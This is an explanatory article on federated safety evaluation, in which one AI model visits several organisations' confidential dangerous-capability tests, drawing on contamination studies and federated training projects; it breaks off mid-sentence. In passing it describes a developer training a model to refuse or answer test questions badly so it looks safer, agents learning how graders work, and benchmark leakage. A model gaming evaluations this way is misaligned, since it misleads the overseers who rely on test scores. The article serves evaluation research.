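# Federated safety evaluation: taking one AI model to several parties' confidential tests

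## Who holds which secret, and why the model has to travel

Federated safety evaluation is a proposed way of testing one AI model on several organisations' confidential tests. The model is taken to each organisation in turn and tested there. Each organisation keeps its own questions, the model's developer keeps control of the model, and nobody sees any results until the last test has ended. The idea is based on federated training, in which a model learns from data held in several places without the data being moved.

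Suppose a company has built a new model and wants to know, before releasing it, whether it could help someone do serious harm. Three outside organisations have relevant tests. A government AI institute has a set of cyberattack tasks. A nuclear weapons laboratory has questions about weapon design, many of them classified. A non-profit has questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The company will not hand over its model, and none of the three organisations will show its test to the company or the other two.

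The company is the developer, and the other three are evaluators. The developer keeps the model's weights secret. These are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model unobserved and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. Each evaluator keeps secret a set of questions or tasks, with their answers or grading rules. All three evaluation sets are for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

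The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for nuclear risks. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was too sensitive, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government. In 2026 the non-profit AVERI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested the same Google model on prompts that Google could not read, as the software non-profit OpenMined recounts in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Developers increasingly rely on outside tests of this kind, but they often give evaluators limited access and information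 and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### What a leaked test still measures

Contamination means test material has reached a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawlers pick up public test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions; question-and-answer collections used for later training include similar items; and some developers add the test on purpose. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact copies misses much of the contamination.

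A secret test has no copies on the web, so it is most likely to enter training data when someone runs it. Evaluators usually test a proprietary model through an API, which sends each question to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, see no clear way for an evaluator to verify the promise. Even Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at Google, acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that questions could accidentally end up in later training despite a contract. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, evaluated OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one as a precaution.

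In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a leaked test distorts a model's score. They trained language models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. They used 0, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162 copies. Each copy replaced an equal amount of other text, so the contaminated models were not trained on more text overall. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly as clean ones, but at around a hundred copies, scores jumped to the ceiling.

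The contaminated models' scores did not reflect mathematical ability. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, scores fell to those of the clean models, which are practically zero at this size. Scores also fell when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

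A finer measure picked up much smaller doses. The researchers tracked the models' loss on the MATH solutions, that is, how improbable a model finds the correct text (lower is better), and fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computation spent on training, R the number of copies, and E the loss that would remain however much computation one spent. C₀ and α set how fast the rest shrinks. E was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model that had read even one copy already had a loss below 3.594, lower than unlimited computation could buy on clean text if the curve holds. That is a long way to stretch a curve from five small models. It is decent evidence that a single copy leaves a trace, and poor evidence of what the trace is worth.

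The copy counts do not carry over to large models either. The biggest model in the experiment was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the MATH test runs to about 1.4 million, so a hundred copies made up about 2 per cent of its training text. A frontier model is trained on trillions of tokens, and a confidential test that slipped in by accident would be a tiny fraction of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that longer training on fresh text weakened the effect.

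Later stages of training are more worrying because they use far less data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examined models with 7 billion weights that other researchers had deliberately trained further on leaked test questions. It measured the leak's effect as the gap between accuracy on the original wording and accuracy on paraphrases, minus the same gap in a clean model. In the standard leak condition, the effect averaged 18.7 percentage points across eight models, though it varied widely between them. Two models that had trained only on the tests' legitimate practice questions showed no gain.

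Xiao and Cheng's title refers to their more reassuring result. Across 47 public models, replacing the original questions with paraphrases barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.997). That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but offers little reassurance to the institute, the laboratory and the non-profit. They want to know whether one model's score passes a fixed danger line, and a difference of 19 points could decide that.

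The 47 models are also old by now. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four recent base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers, though none of this was in its input. It reproduced 96 per cent of the programming test HumanEval and 85 per cent of the general-knowledge test OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. The correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items unaided, but DeepSeek's comparable model lost only 1.5 points under the same rule.

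Grading rules can leak as well as questions. Qin and colleagues found that on 9 of 63 tasks in a test of computer agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden grader. Its predecessor did so on one task. For a task about harmonising a chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro could list the exact vocal ranges that the grader checks, although the task's instructions never mentioned them. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the figures are approximate.

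In tests for dangerous capabilities, the error can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has memorised the non-profit's virology answers looks more dangerous. A developer who has seen the questions could also train the model to refuse those particular questions or answer them badly, which would make it look safer. Bucknall and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran their emission controls in full only when the software recognised the official test. They conclude that evaluators have reason to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions.

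### Hazardous questions and expensive weights

Some tests would have to stay secret even if no model ever trained on them. The answer key to a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains part of the instructions for building one. The laboratory in the opening case must keep its questions secret because they are classified.

The NNSA and Anthropic faced this problem when they built a filter to flag dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so, according to Anthropic, they used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. This approach suits a filter, which only has to recognise a kind of conversation. It would probably work less well for testing how much a model knows about weapons, because the hard questions are classified.

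Developers keep their models' weights secret partly because they are expensive to produce. In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all that spending. The weights and other internals can also reveal the model's design to competitors. A stolen copy can also be misused, since the developer no longer controls it. Dangerous-capability evaluations increase this risk, because an evaluator who wants to see the most a model can do will ask for a version without safeguards. NIST says that developers frequently supply its testers with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

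Some evaluators also want to examine the model's internal computations, where they might find abilities that it conceals in its answers. According to the abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not grant this access because it risks exposing trade secrets.

So in the past one side had to reveal its secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, describes the old choice in high-stakes evaluations as handing over either the prompts or the weights. In practice, developers seldom handed over the weights. Evaluators with close ties to a developer sometimes get them, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights unprotected to keep a test secret.

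### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define this standoff in terms of sets of information. Let M be the developer and E an evaluator. I_M and I_E are the sets of information each has, including models, datasets, procedures and assurances. The private set P_M is the part of I_M that M wants to keep from E, and P_E is the part of I_E that E wants to keep from M. The required set R_E is the part of I_M that E needs for the evaluation, and R_M is the part of I_E that M needs.

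A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, meaning that the developer hides something the evaluator needs, or if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. If neither is empty, the problem is mutual. (The paper's verbal gloss on the first condition swaps the two parties; the symbols give the reading here.)

For the opening case the sets look like this:

| Party | Private set | Required set |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, design and training methods, the version without safeguards | Assurance that evaluators keep to the agreed limits and protect what they receive |
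| Institute | Cyberattack tasks, solutions, scoring programs | Use of the model without safeguards; proof of which version it is |
| Laboratory | Weapon-design questions and answers | The same, inside a classified facility |
| Non-profit | Virology questions, answers, grading rules | The same as the institute |

The first overlap is the version without safeguards, which is in the developer's private set and every evaluator's required set. The second is less obvious, because the developer has no use for the questions themselves. But it wants to know that the institute is running an agreed set of cyberattack tasks and not, say, trying to extract the model. The simplest way to know is to watch, which reveals the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues therefore say only that the developer's need for assurance may "indirectly motivate" observing the evaluator.

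No party has to give up its secrets if each can manage with seeing less of what the others hold. For most tests, the institute needs the model's answers to its tasks but not the weights. The developer needs good evidence about what the institute's programs do with the model, but it doesn't need to see the tasks. An evaluator who wants to inspect the model's internal computations has much less room to reduce what they need to see.

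### Secrets between evaluators

The definition has two parties, and so do most of the proposed remedies, as Bucknall and colleagues observe. The opening case has four parties, the developer and three evaluators (the institute, the laboratory and the non-profit). Each evaluator keeps secrets from the developer and from the other evaluators, and what it keeps secret depends on the other party. For example, the laboratory might show the institute's cleared staff a question that it could never show the non-profit. Describing this requires a separate set P_ij for what each party i keeps from each other party j, rather than a single private set per party. Four parties have twelve such sets, six of them between evaluators, compared with two sets in the original definition.

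Some tests are kept secret for legal reasons. Others are secret out of caution, since every additional reader is another way for a test to reach someone's training data, and an evaluator may well work with several competing developers. Secrecy also helps keep evaluators independent. If the institute has studied the non-profit's questions before writing its own, the developer learns less from agreement between their results.

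Test makers already limit who sees their prompts, even inside a single organisation. In the Google test, AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. Trask and colleagues report that the consortium's working groups wrote the hazard definitions and criteria together, but suppliers provided the prompts under non-disclosure terms, and these were not widely shared even among the groups' members.

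Evaluators need comparatively little from one another. To combine three scores, someone has to know roughly what each test covers and whether any of the tests overlap.

### What moves and what stays

The model has to move because the three evaluators will not show their tests to one another and cannot give them to the developer in readable form. The laboratory is the clearest case, since its questions cannot leave a classified facility and the model must be brought in. The institute and the non-profit have more freedom, and could test the model on a protected machine that belongs to neither them nor the developer.

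Federated training sends one model to several sites and trains it on the data there, so the data never leave their owners. Federated evaluation also sends the model to the data but only tests it, so every site tests the same model. MLCommons already runs a platform of this kind for medical AI, MedPerf, which keeps private data inside the institutions that hold them.

A site that receives a model in readable form can copy it, and no frontier developer would accept that risk with three evaluators at once. The usual solution is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave's hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. The developer can check this statement before sending in the weights, and the evaluator can check it before sending in the questions. A test in which the evaluator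 never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions is called a double-blind evaluation.

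## How a model is trained from site to site

The idea of taking one model from evaluator to evaluator comes from incremental training, a form of federated training in which a model goes from site to site and learns from the data at each. Researchers in medical imaging developed it for hospitals. A hospital with a few hundred scans of a disease usually cannot train a good model alone, and law, ethics or commercial caution often stops it from pooling scans with other hospitals. A trained model takes up much less storage than the scans and does not look like a patient record, so hospitals can exchange it more easily.

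Training at any one site works in the ordinary way. The site's computer runs a small batch of data through the model, calculates the loss (the model's error), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_k(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights and L_k is the loss on the data at site k. ∇L_k is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the step for each batch, and one pass through all the site's data is an epoch. T_k(θ) stands for the weights that result when site k starts from θ and trains for an agreed time.

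### One pass, repeated passes and averaging

The simplest form of incremental training is a single pass, also known as single weight transfer. A coordinator sends the starting weights θ₀ to site 1, which trains them and sends the result to site 2, and so on to the last site, N:

θ_k = T_k(θ_{k−1}), for k = 1, 2, …, N

The model is finished once the last site, site N, has trained it. Cyclical weight transfer works the same way, except that site N sends the weights back to site 1 for another pass through the sites, and each site usually trains the model for less time per visit.

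In federated averaging nothing travels in sequence. A server sends the same weights to all the sites, they train their copies at the same time, and the server averages what comes back:

θ_new = p₁T₁(θ) + p₂T₂(θ) + … + p_N T_N(θ)

The shares p₁ to p_N add up to 1. They can be equal, or proportional to the amount of data at each site. The server then sends out θ_new and the next round begins.

Averaging suits a technology company that trains on millions of phones, each with little computing power. Huang, Bert and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning* that hospitals are in a different position because only a few take part in any one project, each has enough computing power to train the model itself, and a central server is expensive. The hospitals can pass the model directly to one another.

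### A model with a single weight

A model with only one weight is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose training on site A's data moves the weight towards 2, training on site B's data moves it towards 6, and each visit covers half the remaining distance. If the two sites hold equal amounts of data, training on the pooled data would give 4.

The number starts at 0. A moves it to 1, and B then moves it halfway from 1 to 6, which gives 3.5. If B goes first, it moves the number to 3, and A then moves it back to 2.5. The data and the amount of training are the same in both orders, but the results differ because the last site's target counts for twice as much as the first's.

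With averaging, A's copy moves to 1 and B's copy to 3, so the average is 2. There is no order and therefore no order effect. After one round this is the worst of the three results, since each copy has taken only one step and the travelling number has taken two. Further rounds change the picture:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B, repeated | 3.5 | 4.38 | 4.59 | 4.67 |
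| B then A, repeated | 2.5 | 3.13 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| Averaging | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Repeated passes never fully remove the order effect, but shorter visits shrink it. If each visit moves the number a tenth of the way instead of half, repeated A-then-B passes settle at 4.1. Longer visits increase the effect, and if each site trains until the number stops moving, every pass ends at 6, where B leaves it, and A's training has no effect on the result.

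A real model has millions of weights and can often do well on both sites' data at once, so training at the later site need not undo everything the model learned at the earlier one. Experiments have to measure how much it retains.

### The four-hospital simulation

In *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (2017), Chang, Balachandar and colleagues proposed both the single pass and the repeated passes, and tested them on simulated institutions. They took a public competition's retinal photographs, which clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease, and randomly assigned 1,500 patients to each of four institutions. They set aside 3,000 other patients for deciding when to stop training and another 3,000 for the final test. Half of the patients in each group were healthy, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

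The researchers trained a 34-layer image-recognition network in several ways, then repeated the experiment on mammograms and on everyday photographs in 20 categories. In the single pass, the model stayed at each institution until it stopped improving. In the repeated passes, it moved on after a fixed number of epochs, from 20 down to one. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the final test.

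| Training method | Retinal photographs | Mammograms | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution alone (mean of four) | 56.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| Four separate models, outputs averaged | 60.0 | 61.1 | 38.6 |
| Single pass | 68.1 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| Repeated passes, visits of 5 to 20 epochs | 76.1 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| Repeated passes, visits of 1 to 4 epochs | 77.5 | 69.2 | 48.3 |
| All data pooled | 78.7 | 70.7 | 48.9 |

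A single pass closed between a third and a half of the gap between training alone and pooling the data. It did no better than averaging the outputs of four separate models on the mammograms, and slightly worse on the everyday photographs. Repeated passes with short visits closed at least nine-tenths of the gap in all three collections. Short visits did better than long ones, as expected from the one-weight example, but the advantage is small. On the mammograms, with 229 test images, two percentage points amount to fewer than five images.

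Another experiment shows why hospitals found site-to-site training attractive. Chang and colleagues split data from 6,000 patients among 20 institutions, 300 patients to each. A model trained at one institution scored 49.8 per cent, no better than chance. A model passed around all 20, with one epoch of training at each stop, scored 78.7 per cent, the same as a model trained on the pooled data.

These conditions are favourable because all the institutions were random samples of one collection, with equal numbers of patients and equal shares of disease, as the researchers acknowledge. Real hospitals differ in their cameras and patients. The simulation also used a common set of 3,000 patients to determine when the model had stopped improving. In a real project, somebody would have to supply that set and let the others use it.

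### Forgetting between sites

Even among these near-identical institutions, a single pass scored about ten points lower than pooling on the retinal photographs. Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what a model learned from old data, is probably part of the reason. While the model is at site B, every update lowers the loss on B's data without protecting the weights that mattered at site A. Huang and colleagues report that earlier experiments with travelling models, including some on brain tumour scans, all showed performance rising and falling as the model moved from one centre to the next.

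The obvious remedy is to keep some of A's examples and mix them into the training at B. Researchers call this replay, and it is normally out of the question here, because A's examples may not leave A. Huang and colleagues therefore concentrate on methods that add a penalty to the loss at each new site. Several of these methods share one form:

L = L_k(θ) + λ Σ_j Ω_j (θ_j − θ_j^prev)²

The first term is the usual loss at the current site. In the second, θ_j is a single weight, θ_j^prev is its value when the model arrived at the site, and Ω_j is an estimate of how much that weight mattered at earlier sites. This term penalizes changes to a weight more heavily the more it mattered, so training can still change weights that mattered little. λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the loss at the current site.

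The methods differ in how they estimate Ω_j. Elastic weight consolidation calculates it after training from Fisher information, which reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Synaptic intelligence estimates it during training by tracking how far each weight moves. Memory aware synapses measures how much the model's output changes when a weight changes.

Suppose A has fully trained the one-weight model, bringing the weight to 2. Without a penalty, B would move it to 6. If B instead minimises (x − 6)² + λ(x − 2)² with λ = 1, the weight settles at 4, the same as pooling the data would give. A third site would need λ = 2 to match pooling, because the weight it receives already combines two sites. With real models, nobody knows the right λ in advance. If it is too low, the model forgets what it learned at earlier sites, and if it is too high, later sites have almost no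 effect.

Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. Before training starts, site B records how the arriving model responds to B's own data, and then penalises the model during training for moving far from those responses. Incremental moment matching keeps the weights from every site and merges them at the end. Its simplest version takes a plain average, which makes site-to-site training similar to federated averaging. Huang and colleagues also recommend sending the optimiser's settings along with the weights, so that the learning rate does not jump when the model moves to a new site.

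Some of these remedies create more material to protect. The importance estimates in elastic weight consolidation come from the earlier site's data and must be sent with the model. Merging at the end requires someone to keep a copy of the weights from each site.

### The weapons laboratories' Chandler model

Organisations outside medicine now use federated training too. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial in which a model "visits" each institution to train on its data. The model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained at a single institution. The trial used ten million synthetic transactions, and "visits" could mean either incremental training or averaging.

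Two larger projects, one in nuclear weapons research and one in drug discovery, used averaging in synchronised rounds rather than incremental training. They still show what it takes to get organisations with serious secrets to train one model.

The first is Chandler, a prototype language model from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories: Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Each has data it cannot easily share with the others, and commercial models are poor at answering questions about the laboratories' work because they have never seen such data. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, the executives of the laboratories' advanced computing programmes signed a memorandum of understanding that allowed the laboratories to exchange weights and put the rules for managing data and transferring weights in one document. After each phase of training,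 the software collects the three sets of weights, averages them and returns the result.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports the training times. The team started from Meta's openly available Llama models, at sizes of 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and trained them further on about two billion tokens of public scientific papers. It split the papers three ways to imitate the laboratories' separate holdings, which let it compare federated training with training on all the papers in one place.

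| Model size | All text in one place | Sandia's third only | Three laboratories, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

The 70-billion-weight model's times are not longer because it ran on 64 processors, while the smaller models ran on four. The federated runs took eight rounds, and their times can include time spent queuing for a shared supercomputer. At 8 billion weights, the federated run took nearly twice as long as Sandia's third alone, even though all three sites worked at the same time. A single incremental pass would have taken about 45 hours if the other two laboratories were as fast as Sandia, because the three 15-hour visits would happen one after another.

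The hours are for training on public text. For the actual training on internal data, Sandia's first set was about 150 million tokens, and the three laboratories contributed unequal amounts. Someone therefore has to choose the shares p₁ to p₃, and equal shares would give each example from the smallest collection the most influence.

Moving and storing the weights caused much of the difficulty. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes, and the machine that does the averaging needs several copies. The team tried swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen site does the averaging, but went back to a central server for the larger models because the sites' machines had too little memory. Carlson reports that better software has since removed the memory bottleneck. Synchronisation remains a problem, because the server and the sites have to stay in constant contact and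 a lost connection can crash the run, even though in complex training runs they do useful work only a small part of the time. Carlson would like looser timing, which incremental training already allows because only one site works at a time and the others can be offline.

### OpenFold3 and the slowest company

The drug-discovery project trained OpenFold3, an open-source model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have thousands more structures that they do not publish. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda joined together to train the model on theirs. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial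 step in making protein predictions* also covered the partnership.

The results come from Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the platform and, as its vendor, has an interest in favourable figures. The five companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and held back another 1,056 for testing. On the test structures, the share of high-quality predictions of how protein and molecule meet rose from 35.6 to 52.1 per cent. The share in which the model placed the molecule correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent. The federated model also beat every model trained on a single company's data, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to join. The test structures came from the same five companies, so the gains may be smaller on molecules unlike theirs.

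Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* is more useful on how the training ran. Each company trained on 16 processors inside its own computing environment for close to a month. After every ten training steps, it sent an update of roughly two gigabytes, and the next round could not begin until all five updates had arrived. Apheris gives an example in which four companies finish in two minutes and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer. Over 100 rounds, that delay adds up to 40 minutes. If one company's system cannot run at all, the whole cycle stops.

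Apheris chose to wait so that all the companies would contribute equally. Otherwise, the shared model could lean towards whichever company had better computers. In the one-weight model, if A is fast enough to make two visits' worth of progress in each round while B makes one, averaging settles at 3.6 instead of 4, which favours A.

To keep the waiting short, a company could enter a training cycle only when its processors, software and security approvals were in place. Otherwise, it had to join the next cycle. The partners also agreed on common data formats and quality thresholds, and on a way to divide their data into training and test sets without showing each other the data. This way of dividing the data reduced the risk that one company would train the model on structures that another was using to test it.

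How often the sites average their copies affects how well the shared model trains. In Apheris' *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud*, engineers simulated the sites on a single machine with a related protein model. Two sites that averaged every ten steps matched ordinary training. With eight sites on the same schedule, the copies drifted apart and the shared model got worse. Averaging every five steps fixed this, as did having each site use more data per step. When eight sites averaged only every 40 steps, training collapsed. A method called DiLoCo, which applies the averaged change with its own step size and momentum, handled the 40-step gap after careful tuning, though the engineers stopped that run early. The simulated sites all had statistically similar data, so real companies' data would probably make the drift worse.

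MELLODDY, an older project involving ten pharmaceutical companies, also combined the updates of all its partners, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*.

### What intermediate weights reveal

Chang and colleagues assumed that a trained model contains no information that could identify a patient. That may be nearly true of a network that classifies retinal images as healthy or diseased. The assumption is unsafe for language models, which can reproduce text they were trained on, as Baidu's did with a programming test. The weapons laboratories have the same worry about Chandler, and Sandia Lab News reports that they are still researching how to ensure that the model does not memorise or replicate its training data.

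Someone who holds the weights can check for a document they suspect was in the training data without getting the model to recite it. They run the model on the document and see whether the loss is unusually low. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a drop in small models whose training data included a single copy of a test. In practice, the check requires a similar model that was not trained on the document, and the version from before the visit to a laboratory can serve as that comparison. If the loss on a document is much lower with the weights that left the laboratory than with those that arrived, the laboratory probably holds that document or a very similar one.

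In the one-weight model, A's target leaks completely to B. If B knows that the weight was 0 before it went to A and 1 afterwards, and that each visit moves it halfway to the site's target, B can work out that A's target is 2. A real training run has far too many weights and examples for such a simple calculation, but the change in the weights during a visit still comes only from that site's data.

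Mixing makes the inference harder. Let three sites have the targets a, b and c, and let the number start at 0 and visit them in that order. At the end it stands at

a/8 + b/4 + c/2

An outsider who sees only this final number has one equation with three unknowns. Site A knows a, so it can work out b/4 + c/2, but not b or c separately. If anyone publishes the number after each visit, readers can recover all three targets by subtraction. This is the main reason to withhold intermediate weights until the last site has finished. Averaging gives similar protection when three or more sites take part, as long as nobody sees the separate copies. With only two sites, each can use the average and its own copy to work out the other's.

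The update rules do not require such a delay, so withholding until the end is a design choice that a project's organisers have to add. The closest practice in the large projects is the synchronised round, in which no site receives the new shared model until every site has sent its update. But the sites still receive a new model after each round and can compare it with the last one. The proposal for safety evaluation applies the stricter rule to test scores, releasing them only once, at the end.

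The stricter rule is hard to apply in practice to training, because site B needs the model in order to train it. In plain incremental training, B therefore receives the weights that A most wants to keep from it, and B can study them even if it promises not to publish them. To hide the weights from B as well, A would have to send the model encrypted and have it trained inside a secure enclave on B's premises.

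Holding weights back also does not remove what the finished model has memorised. In Apheris' preparatory tests, OpenFold3 began to memorise a small set of recent structures within about 750 steps of further training on them. Apheris says it attacks trained models to confirm that they do not leak the companies' data, but does not describe the attacks. A company that joins such a project would want to see those attacks, and perhaps run its own, before the other four receive the weights.

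## What changes when the visit is a test

In incremental training, every visit changed the model, θ_k = T_k(θ_{k−1}), so each visit depended on all the earlier ones. Federated evaluation leaves the model as it was and produces only a score at each site:

s_k = S_k(θ), for k = 1, 2, …, N

S_k stands for running site k's test and grading the answers, and s_k is the score. θ has no subscript because every site receives the same weights.

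Suppose the one-weight model arrives with its weight at 3, and each site scores it by the distance between that weight and the site's target. Site A, with a target of 2, records 1, and Site B, with a target of 6, records 3. The scores are the same whichever site goes first, or if the sites test two copies at the same time. Order did matter in training, where swapping A and B changed the result of a single pass from 3.5 to 2.5.

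A test therefore avoids the main weakness of incremental training. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2021 competition on brain tumour scans, one team trained its model from site to site and did consistently worse than the teams that used averaging. A test doesn't train the model, so the model can't forget what it learned at earlier sites, and nobody has to average any weights. A language model may still answer the same question differently each time, so repeating a visit can change the score slightly. An evaluator can reduce this random variation by asking each question several times.

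The organiser can also schedule the visits freely. If the institute needs two weeks, the laboratory three and the non-profit one, the visits take six weeks in sequence and three in parallel. A delay at the laboratory postpones the joint release but does not stop the other two from working, whereas in the OpenFold3 project one late company held up every round. But with parallel visits, the developer has to protect three copies of the weights in use at once.

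### What carries over from training

Most of the organisational work is the same for a test as for training.

| | Federated training | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries over** | | |
| Local data | Training data stay with their owners | Questions and answers stay with the evaluators |
| Shared formats | One data format for all sites | One format for prompts, tools and score files |
| Dry runs | Practice on public or artificial data | Practice on harmless questions |
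| Readiness checks | Hardware, software and approvals in place before a cycle | The same before a visit |
| Written agreements | Rules for data and weights | Rules for weights, logs and results |
| **Falls away** | | |
| Forgetting and order effects | Penalties or repeated passes to limit them | None |
| Averaging | Shares to agree, rounds to synchronise | None |
| **Gets harder** | | |
| Control of the weights | Every site normally receives them | No evaluator may read or copy them |
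| Version control | The model is supposed to change | Every site must show that it tested the same version |
| Errors in the data | Other sites' data dilute them | They go straight into that site's score |
| Checking the outcome | Every partner can try the finished model | Nobody can repeat another evaluator's test |

The most serious difficulty is keeping control of the weights. A drug company joins a training project to get the finished model, weights included. An evaluator only needs to use the model during a test, so the developer gains nothing by giving it a readable copy.

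### How questions can still leak

Weights that leave a training site contain traces of its data. Testing does not change the weights, so they cannot contain anything about the questions. The test material can still get out through logs, saved outputs, code and scores.

Logs can leak secret test questions, and they are easy to overlook. A program that crashes often writes the input that caused the crash into its error message, and that input may be a test question. Saved outputs are just as sensitive, because a model's answer usually restates part of the question. Code can also leak material, deliberately or by mistake, for instance if a program supplied with the model sends a report back to its maker.

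Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, estimate that evaluation metrics generally carry orders of magnitude less information than the weight updates exchanged in training. The number of correct answers on a 200-question test has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information, whereas each company's update in the OpenFold3 project came to about 16 billion bits. Karargyris and colleagues add that the evaluation can run without a network connection, which makes it easier to establish exactly what information came out of it.

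Small disclosures add up, however. A list showing which of the 200 questions the model got right contains up to 200 bits of information. A developer that can submit many versions of a model learns something from every score. For example, it could submit two versions that differ only in what they know about one virus, and the difference in scores would indicate how much of the test concerns that virus.

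Participants discussed this problem at a June 2026 meeting, which the Future of Privacy Forum summarised in *Frontiers Workshop* (2026). One participant questioned whether "anonymized, aggregated results" protect anything in particular. The group then discussed studies that link genes to disease, where people later extracted information from statistics whose release the US National Institutes of Health controlled. Participants did not settle who should govern the outputs of a federated evaluation, or how.

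### When a test turns back into training

The sites' scores are independent only if every site starts from the same model. Further training for elicitation, an agent's memory and a developer's patch can each break this condition.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and it sometimes includes further training. If the institute trains the model on cyberattack tasks, the weights will contain traces of those tasks. The institute can still keep its test separate by training a copy and deleting it afterwards. Its score is then S_k(E_k(θ)), where E_k is the extra training at that site, and the next evaluator starts again from θ. If the trained copy is passed to the next evaluator instead, the process becomes incremental training again, with the same order effects and leaks.

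An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and often keeping notes. Notes that remain after a visit are worse than altered weights because they may contain the institute's questions word for word. They could also help the agent with the non-profit's tasks, making the second score depend on the first visit. The usual precaution is to restore the agent's files and memory from a clean copy before each visit. An evaluator may want to do the same between tasks, since an agent can learn from one task how the grader works.

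A developer may also patch the model between visits, perhaps to fix a serious flaw that the institute found. The laboratory then tests a different model than the institute did. The organiser can repeat the institute's test on the patched model or report the scores as belonging to two versions, but cannot honestly present them as results for one model.

A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, makes such a change visible because in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which model and data owners register hashes so that others can check the files without seeing them. For a language model, the hash should cover everything that affects the answers. A hash of the weights alone would miss a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), a new content filter or a change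 in the sampling settings.

### MedPerf's workflow

Most practical experience with federated evaluation is medical, and much of it comes from MedPerf, which MLCommons and its partners proposed in 2021 and launched in 2023.

Four parties take part. A benchmark committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, designs the test. Data owners, usually hospitals, run it. Model owners supply the models, and a platform provider such as MLCommons operates the server that coordinates the work. Software travels between them in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Karargyris and colleagues describe the following sequence:

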